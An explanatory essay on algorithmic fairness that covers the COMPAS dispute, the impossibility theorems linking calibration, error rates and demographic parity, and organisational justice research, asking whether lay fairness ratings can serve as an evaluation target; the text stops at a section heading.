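# Can lay fairness judgments serve as an evaluation target when formal fairness criteria conflict?

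## The question and the terms needed to follow it

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether predictive models treat people fairly. Courts, banks and hospitals use such models to estimate who will reoffend, repay a loan or fall ill. Researchers have proposed several mathematical criteria for fairness, but a model usually cannot meet all of them at once when groups differ in how often the predicted outcome occurs. One response is to ask ordinary people which models or outputs are fair and evaluate models against their answers. A lay fairness judgment is a non-expert's rating or choice about how fair a system, its outputs or its procedure is. It is an open question whether such judgments can serve as an evaluation target, meaning the quantity that evaluators score a system against and that its builders will therefore try to raise.

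### The dispute over COMPAS

The best-known conflict between fairness criteria concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that Northpointe (now Equivant) sold to American courts. It scores each defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, and judges consult the score in decisions such as whom to release before trial. The tool does not use race as an input, but *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an article for the investigative news organisation ProPublica, called it biased against black defendants.

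The evidence came from Broward County, Florida. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* matched the scores of people who entered the county's system in 2013 and 2014 to criminal records, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. It treated any score above 4 as a flag. Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged 45 per cent of the black defendants and 23 per cent of the white ones. Among those who were arrested again, it had left 28 per cent of the black defendants and 48 per cent of the white ones unflagged.

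Northpointe answered that a given score meant the same thing whatever the defendant's race, and it was right, or very nearly. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016), in *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*, reanalysed about 5,000 of the cases and found that among defendants who scored 7, 60 per cent of those who were white and 61 per cent of those who were black reoffended. The rates were roughly equal at all ten score levels.

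ProPublica's reply accepted that about 60 per cent of flags were correct in both groups, but argued that this figure reflected the perspective of the tool's customers, who are mainly judges. A judge wants to know how often a flag is right, while a defendant who is not going to reoffend worries about being flagged anyway. In Broward County, the chance of that was about twice as high for black defendants as for white defendants.

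So both sides had described the same scores correctly. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, explains that the two measures count the same false alarms but divide them by different totals. Northpointe's measure divides them by the number of people with a given prediction, and ProPublica's by the number who did not reoffend. If one group reoffends more often, a tool whose flags are equally reliable for everyone will flag a larger share of that group. The group will then have more false alarms and proportionally fewer non-reoffenders to divide them by, so its rate on ProPublica's measure will be higher. Later proofs showed that the conflict arises generally, not only in the Florida data.

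### The four-cell table and the group criteria

Any yes-or-no prediction sorts people into four cells, according to what the model predicted and what then happened. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017) labels the cells a, b, c and d. A "positive" is the outcome the model is built to detect, even when that outcome is unwelcome. The table below shows the four cells for COMPAS, using ProPublica's counts.

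| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **New arrest** | a, true positives: 1,369 black, 505 white | b, false negatives: 532 black, 461 white |
| **No new arrest** | c, false positives: 805 black, 349 white | d, true negatives: 990 black, 1,139 white |

The base rate is the share of a group who have the outcome being predicted, (a + b) / (a + b + c + d). Here it is 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the model flags, c / (c + d). The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the model fails to flag, b / (a + b). Each fairness criterion requires a particular quantity to be equal in every group.

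| Criterion | What must be equal across groups | Formula | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive parity | How often a flag is correct | a / (a + c) | 63% | 59% |
| Calibration | How often people with the same score have the outcome | people with the outcome at score s / all people at score s | 61% at score 7 | 60% at score 7 |
| Demographic parity | How often people receive a positive prediction | (a + c) / (a + b + c + d) | 59% | 35% |
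| Equalised odds | The false positive rate and the false negative rate | c / (c + d) and b / (a + b) | 45% and 28% | 23% and 48% |
| Equal opportunity | How often the model correctly identifies people who have the (favourable) outcome | a / (a + b); for COMPAS, d / (c + d) | 55% | 77% |

Calibration extends predictive parity from a single flag to every level of the score. It requires the probability P(Y = 1 | S = s), where Y is the outcome and S the score, to be the same in each group for every s. The textbook chapter *Classification* explains that swapping the event and the condition in this kind of probability gives the family of criteria that includes equalised odds. Predictive parity uses the share of flagged people who had the outcome, while equalised odds uses the share of people with the outcome who were flagged.

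The formula for equal opportunity depends on which outcome is coded as positive. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced the criterion, along with equalised odds, in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. They had in mind an advantageous outcome, such as repaying a loan. People who would repay should have the same chance of getting the loan, whatever their group. In the COMPAS data the coded outcome is a new arrest, so applying the formula literally would equalise the chance that a future reoffender gets a flag, even though a flag is not an opportunity. The people with a claim to the favourable decision are those who will not reoffend. For them, equal opportunity means an equal chance of a low score, which is the same as equal false positive rates. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) also interpret the criterion this way in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*.

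*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how the reporters had built their dataset, which raised the two-year reoffending rate for all defendants from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. The mistake distorts the base rates and the share of correct flags but barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's central complaint still holds. It is harder to correct for the difference between arrests and offences. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that heavier policing of mostly black neighbourhoods may lead to more arrests for the same conduct. Some of the difference in base rates, which makes the criteria conflict, may therefore come from policing.

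### Fairness to groups and fairness to individuals

All the criteria in the table compare group totals. Hardt and colleagues call such measures "oblivious" because anyone can compute them from the outcomes, the predictions and people's group membership, without knowing what information the model used or why. This helps auditors, who often cannot inspect a commercial product's workings, but it also lets a model satisfy a criterion in ways that look plainly unfair. A lender could achieve demographic parity by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from another, as long as it accepted the same percentage of each group. Calibration also permits unfair decisions. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that scores applicants by neighbourhood alone, ignoring income and credit history. If people from both groups default equally often within each neighbourhood, the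 scores are calibrated, but the bank can still use them to reject creditworthy minority applicants who live in neighbourhoods with high default rates.

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, started from individuals instead. Their principle, now known as individual fairness, is that a model should treat similar people similarly. To make this exact they suppose a measure d(x, y) of how different two people x and y are for the task at hand, running from 0 to 1. The model M assigns each person a set of probabilities over the possible decisions, and the condition is

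D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D is the distance between the two sets of probabilities. If two loan applicants differ by 0.05 and the bank can only approve or refuse, their chances of approval may differ by at most five percentage points.

Somebody has to supply the metric d. Dwork and colleagues wanted it to express the truth about who is similar or, where the truth is unavailable, the best approximation "as agreed upon by society". They imagined that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might propose it and that it would stay open to public argument. People who disagree about what makes two applicants alike will disagree about d, so individual fairness still requires a choice between conceptions of fairness.

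### The proposal, in three versions

The proofs of conflict do not settle which fairness criterion to use, but some researchers think philosophical argument can, which would leave the public no choice to make. Corbett-Davies and Goel hold that the proofs mostly concern poor criteria, and that it is often better to estimate risk as accurately as possible and treat equally risky people alike. Long argues that equal false positive rates do not track fairness at all. When base rates differ, equalising false positive rates would require courts to detain white defendants at some risk scores at which black defendants go free.

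Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, proposed another way to resolve the conflict. They reasoned that because algorithmic predictions affect people's lives, the right criterion for a given setting is the one that matches people's own idea of fairness there. They call the approach descriptive, meaning that it studies the moral attitudes people actually have. But moving from "people find this fair" to "the model should satisfy this" requires a moral claim that a survey cannot establish.

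The proposal comes in three versions, which ask quite different things of the people consulted.

People can choose a criterion, whose formula is then used for all later measurement. They may choose it indirectly, as in the experiments of Srivastava and colleagues, where each participant saw two algorithms' predictions for ten imaginary people, together with the true outcomes, and said which algorithm was more discriminatory. After at most 20 such pairs, a program worked out which criterion best fitted the answers. Researchers can also offer a list of criteria. In *I think this is fair*, a 2025 study of stakeholders, participants could choose from eight ready-made criteria or define their own. They most often picked counterfactual fairness (31 times), which requires that a prediction would have been the same if the person had belonged to a different group. Custom definitions came next, with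 28 selections, ahead of equal opportunity with 20. This makes it harder to use people's choices to decide between existing formulas, because much of what they wanted was not on the list.

People can also rate outputs directly, without using a criterion. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 participants to rate models for detecting cancer in two racial groups on a scale from 1 (most unfair) to 7 (most fair). One question presented three models: one with 88 per cent accuracy for both groups, one with 83 per cent for both, and one with 88 per cent for one group and 78 per cent for the other. The researchers recruited through an engineering department's mailing lists, graduate dormitories and data-science groups on LinkedIn, so the sample was not representative of the public, but the format is typical. Participants' ratings are used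 as the score, and every new system needs new ratings.

People can also rate the whole procedure, including whether those affected received an explanation, had a say or could appeal. Researchers who study workplace fairness have long distinguished who gets what from how the decision is reached. *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026) applied that research to Kiva, an online lending platform, and tried to develop fairness indicators with participants. Most participants found it hard to say which indicators would help, because definitions of fairness vary so much. One wondered whether it was a fairness issue that some lenders had lost money without understanding that this could happen, which a four-cell table would not show.

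### Four tests for an evaluation target

Ratings can record opinion well and still be a bad thing to optimise. An evaluation target should pass four tests under any version of the proposal.

An evaluation target should separate systems that meet different criteria. In a made-up example from Berk and colleagues, half of 1,000 women and two thirds of 1,500 men fail on parole. One tool has false positive and false negative rates of 40 per cent for both sexes, which satisfies equalised odds, but its predictions of success are right 60 per cent of the time for women and only 43 per cent for men. Retuning the tool for men raises that 43 per cent to 60, but it also cuts the men's false negative rate to 20 per cent while the women's stays at 40. Someone has to choose between the two versions, and a lay panel's ratings don't help if it gives both 5 out of 7.

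The answers should also be stable. If a panel rates a lending model 6 on Monday and 3 on Friday, though the model, the question and the background facts are unchanged, a builder can learn nothing from either rating. Changes that follow new information are harder to judge. Participants in a study by Tong and colleagues preferred equal accuracy across groups when they didn't know how accurate a model could be for each group separately, but often preferred unequal accuracy once they learned that the achievable accuracy differed. This change may well be sensible, but it means that the rating applies to the system together with its description, which somebody has to write.

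Raters may also disagree. If half a panel rates a model 7 and the other half rates it 1, the average is 4, the same as if everyone had rated it 4. The COMPAS dispute could easily split a panel this way, between people who think like judges and people who think like defendants. An evaluation target should have either agreement among raters or a defensible way of combining their answers. Evaluators need a reason for taking the mean, following the majority or giving extra weight to the people the model affects.

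Finally, the score should not rise when the decisions stay the same. Suppose a bank keeps refusing the same applicants on the same grounds but starts sending them a courteous letter of explanation, and its fairness ratings go up. If the ratings were supposed to measure who gets loans, the bank has improved its score without changing its lending. If they were supposed to cover the whole procedure, the letter may be a real improvement, but a higher rating is no longer evidence that the lending itself has become fairer.

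## Proofs that fairness criteria conflict

In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers studying educational and employment tests proposed several definitions of a fair test and proved that these definitions could not all hold at once. Computer scientists largely rediscovered the problem after the COMPAS dispute, when several teams published proofs at about the same time. The simplest proof, in Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), uses only the four-cell table and some algebra.

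### An equation that ties the error rates together

Let n be the number of people in a group and p its base rate. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flags that are correct, and predictive parity requires it to be equal across groups. FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. The derivation uses the cell labels a to d from the earlier table and has four steps.

1. The group has pn people with the outcome and (1 − p)n people without it.
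2. The model misses a share FNR of the people with the outcome and flags the rest, so the number of true positives is a = (1 − FNR) × pn.
3. By definition PPV = a / (a + c), so the number of false positives is c = a × (1 − PPV) / PPV.
4. The false positive rate is c / [(1 − p)n]. Once a and c are written out, n cancels.

The result is

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

The equation holds for any yes-or-no model because it only rearranges counts. If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the second and third factors are the same for both, so if their base rates differ, their FPRs must differ too. The only exception is a model whose flags are never wrong, because the FPR is then zero for both groups.

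Suppose a model flags people in two groups of 1,000. The outcome occurs in half of group A and a fifth of group B, and the model has a PPV of 80 per cent and an FNR of 20 per cent in both groups. In group A, it flags 400 of the 500 people with the outcome. Those 400 are 80 per cent of its flags, so it also flags 100 of the 500 people without the outcome, an FPR of 20 per cent. In group B, it flags 160 of the 200 people with the outcome and 40 of the 800 without it, an FPR of 5 per cent. People without the outcome are therefore four times as likely to be flagged if they are in group A.

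A builder could try to remove the difference by changing the flags in group B, with these results:

| | Correct flags | False flags | PPV | FNR | FPR | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 400 | 100 | 80% | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| Group B, same PPV and FNR as A | 160 | 40 | 80% | 20% | 5% | 20% |
| Group B, same FPR and FNR as A | 160 | 160 | 50% | 20% | 20% | 32% |
| Group B, same share flagged as A (best case) | 200 | 300 | 40% | 0% | 37.5% | 50% |

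Equalised odds adds 120 false flags in group B without identifying anyone else who has the outcome, and half the flags there are now wrong. Demographic parity requires 500 flags in group B, where only 200 people have the outcome, so the PPV cannot exceed 40 per cent even if the model flags all 200. The builder could instead leave group B unchanged and lower the FPR in group A to 5 per cent. With the PPV still at 80 per cent, that allows only 25 false flags and 100 correct ones, so the model would miss 400 of the 500 people in group A who have the outcome.

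This is why changing the cutoff could not have settled the argument over COMPAS. Chouldechova points out that COMPAS's error rates had to differ between black and white defendants at any cutoff where its flags were equally reliable for both groups. The rates still differed considerably at the stricter cutoff of 7 that some of ProPublica's critics preferred.

### The theorem for risk scores

Many tools give a probability and leave the yes-or-no decision to someone else. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for these tools. They considered three conditions:

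- **Calibration within groups:** of the people in each group with a score of v, a share v have the outcome. This is slightly stricter than requiring a score to mean the same thing in each group, because the score must also be the true frequency.
- **Balance for the negative class:** people without the outcome have the same average score in each group.
- **Balance for the positive class:** people with the outcome have the same average score in each group.

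The two balance conditions extend the requirement of equal false positive and false negative rates from flags to scores. The theorem is that a score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

The proof starts from calibration. If 100 people in a group have a score of 0.3, then 30 of them have the outcome, and their scores also add up to 30. Adding up over every score, the group's total score equals the number of its members who have the outcome, so its average score equals its base rate p. Now let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it. The group's average is a mixture of the two, which gives

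(1 − p)x + py = p, or x = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − y).

The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. But if y is 0.8, x has to be 0.2 in a group with a base rate of 50 per cent and 0.05 in a group with a base rate of 20 per cent. The two equations agree only when y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, both groups have the same equation and the conflict disappears. A tool can then meet all three conditions by giving everyone the base rate as their score, though that score would not distinguish between people.

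The proof holds however the scores were produced, so a judge who estimated risk by intuition would face the same limit. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, in which a score can come very close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are close to perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

### Demographic parity conflicts with the others too

The conflict between demographic parity and calibration follows from the first step of that proof. A calibrated score's average in each group equals that group's base rate, so groups with different base rates cannot have the equal average scores that demographic parity requires.

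Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, show that demographic parity and equalised odds can both hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the classifier is random. They imagine a bank that preselects mortgage applicants, where one third of experienced workers and one tenth of young workers repay on time. In one version of the example, the bank preselects 30 per cent of the people who would repay and 30 per cent of those who would not, in both age groups. This satisfies both criteria, but it selects applicants no better than drawing lots would. If the model improved so that it picked 80 per cent of the good applicants and 20 per cent of the bad ones in each group, it would still satisfy equalised odds, but the bank would preselect 40 per cent of experienced workers and 26 per cent of young ones, which violates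 demographic parity.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) proves the general result for scores. It compares three notions of fairness: scores have the same distribution in each group, scores have the same distribution in each group among people with the same outcome, and a given score corresponds to the same chance of the outcome in each group. When base rates differ between groups, an informative score can satisfy at most one of these unless it predicts outcomes perfectly.

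A single flag is less constrained than a full score. In the example above, the model could flag 200 people in group A, 160 of them correctly, as it does in group B. Both groups would then have the same PPV and the same share flagged. But among the 800 people not flagged in each group, 340 in group A would have the outcome, compared with 40 in group B. Meeting two criteria at one cutoff can therefore leave a large inequality that neither criterion measures.

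### Ways round the theorems and their price

The theorems concern exact equality, which few organisations need. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, asked whether the criteria can be met together if small gaps are acceptable. The equation shows why allowing small gaps helps. With base rates of 50 and 40 per cent, a PPV of 80 per cent and an FNR of 20 per cent in both groups, the false positive rates are 20 and 13 per cent. If the PPV in the second group falls to 77 per cent, its false positive rate rises to 16 per cent, and the groups differ by less than five percentage points on all three measures.

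Bell and colleagues found that a margin of five points was enough to keep FPR, FNR and PPV roughly equal across groups when base rates differed by up to ten points, and sometimes by up to 20. They also examined real records, including Ukrainian exam results and Taiwanese loans, in 32 combinations of prediction task and sensitive attribute. In all but three, at least one selection of people kept the gaps in all three measures within their margin. Base rates near 50 per cent helped. One American task had solutions even though base rates differed by 21 points between racial groups, while a German-language exam in Ukraine, where few pupils were in the positive class, had none with a difference of 18 points between rural and urban pupils.

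These results give model builders only limited encouragement. The optimisation program used everyone's true outcome to find fair selections in the records, whereas a real model has to find them from incomplete information. Dividing people into finer groups, for instance by race and sex together, also tends to widen the gaps in base rates and leave fewer solutions. Deciding whether a five-point gap is small enough is itself a judgment about fairness.

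Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, avoid the conflict in another way, by requiring the score to be calibrated and the decisions based on it to have equal error rates. In the equalised-odds version of the example, suppose flagged people score 0.8 in group A and 0.5 in group B, and unflagged people score 0.2 and about 0.06. Every score matches the true frequency of the outcome, and flagging everyone who scores at least 0.5, whatever their group, produces exactly the decisions that have equal error rates.

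This works only if the cutoff falls between the scores of flagged and unflagged people in both groups. At a cutoff of 0.6, nobody in group B would be flagged. Better data makes the condition easier to meet, because more accurate predictions allow more combinations of error rates.

The PPV remains unequal, so the method does not achieve predictive parity. It also has to change some people's scores at random. In a test on American survey data, Reich and Vijaykumar used the ability to pay rent, mortgage and utilities as a proxy for creditworthiness. The most accurate score would have led a lender to approve 79.5 per cent of creditworthy people with more education and 66.1 per cent of those with less. Their method brought both figures to 72.7 per cent and raised the lender's loss, measured in weighted errors, from 0.517 to 0.532. Simply removing sensitive information from the data raised the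 loss to 0.591 and lowered the approval rates to 60.3 and 51.8 per cent.

Both of these approaches take base rates as given. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, drop that assumption. In their model, people decide whether to comply with a rule, such as a tax law, knowing that an algorithm will classify them. Compliance has a private cost c, and the favourable decision is worth r. A person complies if

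c ≤ r × (chance of the favourable decision after complying − chance of it after not complying).

The base rate of compliance therefore depends on the algorithm and on r, which Penn and Patty call the stakes. An institution can equalise the error rates and then adjust the stakes until both groups comply equally often. Equal base rates are one of the exceptions to the theorems, so the algorithm then satisfies predictive parity as well.

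Equal compliance often requires the same decision to have different consequences for different groups. In one example, complying is harder throughout one group, and only 16 per cent of its members would comply without an incentive, against 50 per cent of the other group. Raising the stakes for the first group alone brings it up to 50 per cent. In a second example, the difficulty of complying is distributed so that the same strong incentive for everybody brings both groups to 84 per cent, and no unequal treatment is necessary. In a third, equal stakes can produce equal compliance only by penalising compliance, which lowers both groups to 16 per cent. The model applies to behaviour that people can still change, and not to a medical diagnosis or a past conviction.

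### Why a longer checklist does not settle the matter

Smola and Smola prove that no finite list of criteria can certify that a model is fair. When no model can meet every criterion exactly, an auditor therefore cannot certify fairness by testing a model against a long list of compatible criteria instead.

The argument treats each fairness criterion as a requirement that some function of people's data, such as whether the model approves them, have the same average in both groups. The groups' data can differ in far more ways than any finite list of criteria measures, so the groups can match on every listed average and still differ. The remaining difference defines a new criterion that the model violates. For example, a lender might approve equal shares of two groups at its present cutoff but very unequal shares at a stricter one. Adding the stricter cutoff to the list would still leave all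 the others unchecked. Unlike the earlier theorems, this one holds even when base rates are equal.

The theorem uses a demanding definition of fairness, which counts any difference between the groups' data as a potential violation. The criterion missing from the list might be one that nobody has a moral reason to care about. Smola and Smola also show that well-chosen criteria can account for nearly all of the difference. In the COMPAS data, what remained after the best two criteria was too small to measure. But those two were best in a mathematical sense, and they need not match anything a defendant would recognise as fair treatment.

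They also put a number on the cost of useful prediction. For a yes-or-no decision, their bound is

gap in share flagged + larger gap in error rates ≥ base-rate gap × (1 − FNR − FPR).

The last factor measures how well the flag separates people with the outcome from people without it. In the equalised-odds version of the example, this factor is 0.6 and the base rates differ by 30 points, so the two gaps must add up to at least 18 points. Because the error rates are equal, the whole 18-point gap is in the shares flagged, which are 50 and 32 per cent. A builder can shift the disparity from one measure to another but cannot reduce the total without making the flags less informative.

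Some inequality arises even when there is only one fairness criterion to satisfy. *No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) traces it to three causes: outcomes that are inherently harder to predict for some people, limited data about small groups, and models too simple to capture a group's patterns. Suppose the best possible model is wrong about 20 per cent of one group and 5 per cent of another. Equal accuracy then requires an error rate of at least 20 per cent for both groups, so the builder would have to make the model worse for the second group.

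### Different error rates under a single threshold

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that a gap in error rates is often just the result of accurate and even-handed decisions. Two hypothetical groups, each with 1,000 people whose risk of reoffending is known exactly, illustrate the point. In group C, 500 people have an 80 per cent risk and 500 have a 20 per cent risk. In group D, 100 have an 80 per cent risk and 900 have a 20 per cent risk. A court detains everyone whose risk is above 50 per cent.

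The court treats people with the same risk identically, and in both groups 80 per cent of the people it detains would reoffend. Yet the false positive rate is 20 per cent in group C (100 of 500 people who would not reoffend) and under 3 per cent in group D (20 of 740). The false negative rate is 20 per cent in group C and 69 per cent in group D. The rates differ because more people in group C are above the threshold, which is the same for everyone.

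Whether a court applies the same standard to both groups depends on how it treats people at the margin, whose risk is close to the threshold. An error rate also averages in people far from the margin, whom the court would treat the same way under any reasonable threshold, so it reflects the whole distribution of risk as well as the court's standard. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

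The court could raise the false positive rate in group D to 20 per cent by detaining 160 of the group's low-risk members. These people would have the same 20 per cent risk as the 500 people in group C who go free. Corbett-Davies and Goel object to requiring equal error rates mainly because the requirement leads to decisions of this kind, which can harm members of every group.

Corbett-Davies and Goel's alternative needs good estimates of risk, which sometimes require information that many people would want a model to ignore. Women are usually less likely to become violent later than men with similar criminal records, so a score that ignores sex overstates women's risk. Some jurisdictions, including Wisconsin, use separate tools for men and women for this reason. They also accept that a single threshold is sometimes wrong. For example, a bank might justifiably use different lending standards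 for different groups if this improved the distribution of wealth in the long run.

### Whether every criterion measures fairness

Long goes further and thinks equal false positive rates have nothing to do with fairness. His example is a caving trip that is dangerous for people over six feet tall. The organisers don't know anyone's height, so they exclude people with a long stride, which predicts height equally well for men and women. Among people short enough to go, they might wrongly exclude 20 of 100 women and 40 of 80 men, giving false positive rates of 20 and 50 per cent. As with COMPAS, equal rates would require a different cutoff for each group, here a shorter stride for women than for men.

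Long holds that a fair procedure sets a threshold that gives proper weight to the interests of each person who might suffer a wrong decision. Changing the threshold for one group to equalise false positive rates gives its members' interests a different weight. He also considers a programme that pays cash to defendants at high risk of rearrest. Equalising false positive rates in that programme would require black defendants to show a higher risk than white defendants to receive the money.

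Brian Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) uses an even simpler case. Everyone has a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and stands in one of two rooms. In the first room, half the coins have a 90 per cent chance of heads and half have a 10 per cent chance. In the second, the chances are 60 and 40 per cent. An algorithm reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above one half. This does not seem unfair to anyone because of their room. Yet although both rooms have a base rate of 50 per cent, the false positive rate is 10 per cent in the first and 40 per cent in the second, and the PPVs are 90 and 60 per cent. Hedden concludes that, of the usual criteria, only calibration within groups could be necessary for fairness.

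Michele Loi and Christoph Heitz (2022) question even that exception in *Is Calibration a Fairness Requirement?*. They understand unfairness as wrongful discrimination, and describe cases where a lack of calibration between groups is discriminatory and others where it is not. Calibration also does not guarantee fairness, since the bank that scored applicants by neighbourhood alone was calibrated but still unfair.

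Defenders of group criteria have several answers to Hedden. In *People Are Not Coins*, Eleonora Viganò, Corinna Hertweck and colleagues (2022) reply that his algorithm is given each coin's own chance of landing heads, whereas a real model predicts a person's outcome from data about other people. A group criterion might be irrelevant to the first kind of prediction and still matter for the second. The reply also has some force against the caving example, where a man who is short for his stride is disadvantaged by a pattern found in other people.

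Unequal error rates can also have unequal consequences even when their cause is innocent. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives a longer sentence to everyone who is flagged. Among people who would not have reoffended, the average extra sentence differs between groups by the extra time multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a flag adds 12 months, the false positive rates of 20 per cent in group A and 5 per cent in group B mean that these people serve an average of 2.4 undeserved months in group A and 0.6 in group B. The burden on group A is heavier even if, as Long could reply, the court gave equal weight to each person's interests.

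Incentives are another reason to care about error rates. In the model Penn and Patty use, equal error rates mean that complying improves people's chances by the same amount in both groups. In groups A and B, with equal PPV and FNR, complying raises the chance of avoiding a flag from 20 to 80 per cent in group A, but from 20 to 95 per cent in group B. If people can choose whether to comply, members of group A gain less by doing so. This is a plausible complaint about fairness, and calibrating the score does not address it.

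The philosophical arguments show that a gap in error rates does not prove that anyone acted unfairly, but they are less successful in showing that the gap never matters. An auditor who found such a gap at the neighbourhood-scoring bank would have good reason to look more closely at how the bank estimated risk, even if equalising the rates was the wrong remedy.

### What remains to be chosen

For groups A and B, the proofs leave a few options. In one, people in group A who don't have the outcome are four times as likely to get a flag as people in group B who don't have it. In another, 120 more people in group B get a false flag. In a third, the model misses 300 more people in group A who have the outcome. The choice of criterion determines which people the model gets wrong, and the right choice may depend on whether a flag leads to prison, a refused loan or an offer of help. Someone must also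 decide which groups to compare, how large a gap to tolerate and whether the same decision may have different consequences for different groups.

A court that rejects all group criteria must still make a value judgment when it sets a single risk threshold. Chouldechova cites estimates that failing to flag a future reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as harmful as a false flag. To minimise the total harm from its errors, a court would set its threshold at a risk of about 28 per cent on the lower estimate and about 6 per cent on the higher one. In groups C and D, 1,400 people have a risk of 20 per cent, so they would all go free at the 28 per cent threshold but be detained at the 6 per cent threshold.

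## What workplace research found about how people judge fairness

Psychologists have studied perceived fairness at work for decades, in a field called organisational justice. They ask employees how fair they find decisions about pay, promotion or dismissal, and study the causes and effects of those judgments. This research is the closest precedent for scoring a predictive model by lay fairness judgments.

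*Designing Fair AI for Managing Employees in Organizations* (Robert, Pierce and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the three main kinds of fairness with a woman who believes her employer underpays her. Her pay is a matter of distributive fairness, and whether the company gives her a fair way to appeal is a matter of procedural fairness. If her manager becomes rude after she appeals, the rudeness is a failure of interactional fairness, even if she won the appeal.

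### Outcomes: equity, equality and need

In the 1960s the psychologist J. Stacy Adams proposed that employees judge their pay by comparison. They care less about the amount than about the ratio between what they get out of the job (the outcome) and what they put in (the input, which includes education and experience as well as effort). Pay is equitable when

own outcome / own input = other person's outcome / other person's input.

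Suppose Ana works 40 hours for £800 and Ben works 20 hours for £400. If hours are the only input, both have a pay-to-input ratio of 20, so the pay is equitable even though Ana earns twice as much. But Ana may think that her ten years of experience make each of her hours worth 1.25 of Ben's. She then counts her input as 50, which lowers her ratio to 16, and she would need £1,000 to match Ben's ratio. Ben may disagree that experience matters in this job. The formula cannot settle their disagreement, and Colquitt, Conlon and colleagues (2001), in *Justice at the Millennium*, note that Adams regarded the whole comparison as subjective.

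People often overestimate their own contributions, as Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) point out in *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions*, so they tend to think outcomes that benefit them are fair. Whether an outcome is fair and whether it favours them are different questions, but in practice people's answers mix the two. This is a problem for any panel whose members have a stake in the decision.

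Equity is only one way to share things out. If three colleagues receive a joint bonus of £900, and one did half the work, one a third and one a sixth, equity gives them £450, £300 and £150, while equality gives them £300 each. A rule of need might give most of the money to the one with a sick child, however little work that person did. Morton Deutsch argued in 1975 that people favour equity when they want the group to be productive, equality when they want good relations between members, and need when they want to promote the members' welfare.

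If Deutsch was right, asking the public for one correct fairness criterion to cover every use makes little sense. The same person could, without contradiction, want business loans awarded by merit and emergency aid by need. An evaluator would have to ask about each use of a model separately and say what the model was for, since a description that stressed efficiency might lead people to apply a different rule from one that stressed hardship.

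### Procedures: voice and Leventhal's six rules

Until 1975, researchers mostly studied outcomes. That year, John Thibaut and Laurens Walker published a book on how people in legal disputes react to the procedures used to settle them. They distinguished process control, which is influence over what the decision maker hears, from decision control, which is influence over the decision itself. Process control includes the chance to present evidence and enough time to do it. In arbitration, for example, the parties argue their case but a third party decides.

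Thibaut and Walker found that disputants would give up control over the decision as long as they kept control over the process. Later researchers called process control "voice." One of the most replicated findings in the field is that people find a procedure fairer when it gives them a voice.

Gerald Leventhal extended the study of procedures beyond the courtroom. In 1980 he listed six rules that a procedure should follow for people to see it as fair. The examples in the table are about a hypothetical bank that decides on loans.

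| Rule | What the procedure should do | How a bank might break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Work the same way for different people and at different times | It asks only some applicants for proof of income |
| Bias suppression | Keep favouritism and the decision maker's own interests out | Its loan officers earn a commission on certain approvals |
| Accuracy | Collect and use correct information | It relies on a credit file that mixes up two people with the same name |
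| Correctability | Provide a way to challenge and reverse mistakes | It treats every refusal as final |
| Representativeness | Take account of the views of all the groups that the decision affects | It sets its rules without hearing from self-employed people |
| Ethicality | Respect personal or prevailing moral standards | It buys information about applicants' health |

Representativeness overlaps with voice but differs from it. An applicant who explains a missed payment to the bank is using her voice. If the bank consults a group of self-employed people before writing its rules, they are represented even though none of them has argued an individual case.

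### Treatment: respect and explanation

A procedure can follow all six rules while the people who run it are rude or evasive. In 1986 Robert Bies and Joseph Moag argued that employees also judge how decision makers treat them during the procedure, which is called interactional fairness. Later researchers divided it into interpersonal fairness, which concerns politeness, dignity and respect, and informational fairness, which concerns whether explanations are truthful and adequate.

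Sensitive treatment seems to mainly change how people feel about the outcome, and can make a bad one easier to bear, while explanations seem to mainly change how people judge the procedure, because they give people the information they need to judge it.

Researchers long disagreed about whether treatment is separate from procedure. In 1990 Bies withdrew his claim that it is, and many researchers measured both on a single scale. Later studies that measured them separately found different effects. In one, fair procedures affected employees mainly by making the organisation seem supportive, while fair treatment did so by improving their relationship with their supervisor. This matters for automated decisions, where there may be no supervisor and the only treatment a person receives may be a notice on a screen.

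### The fair process effect

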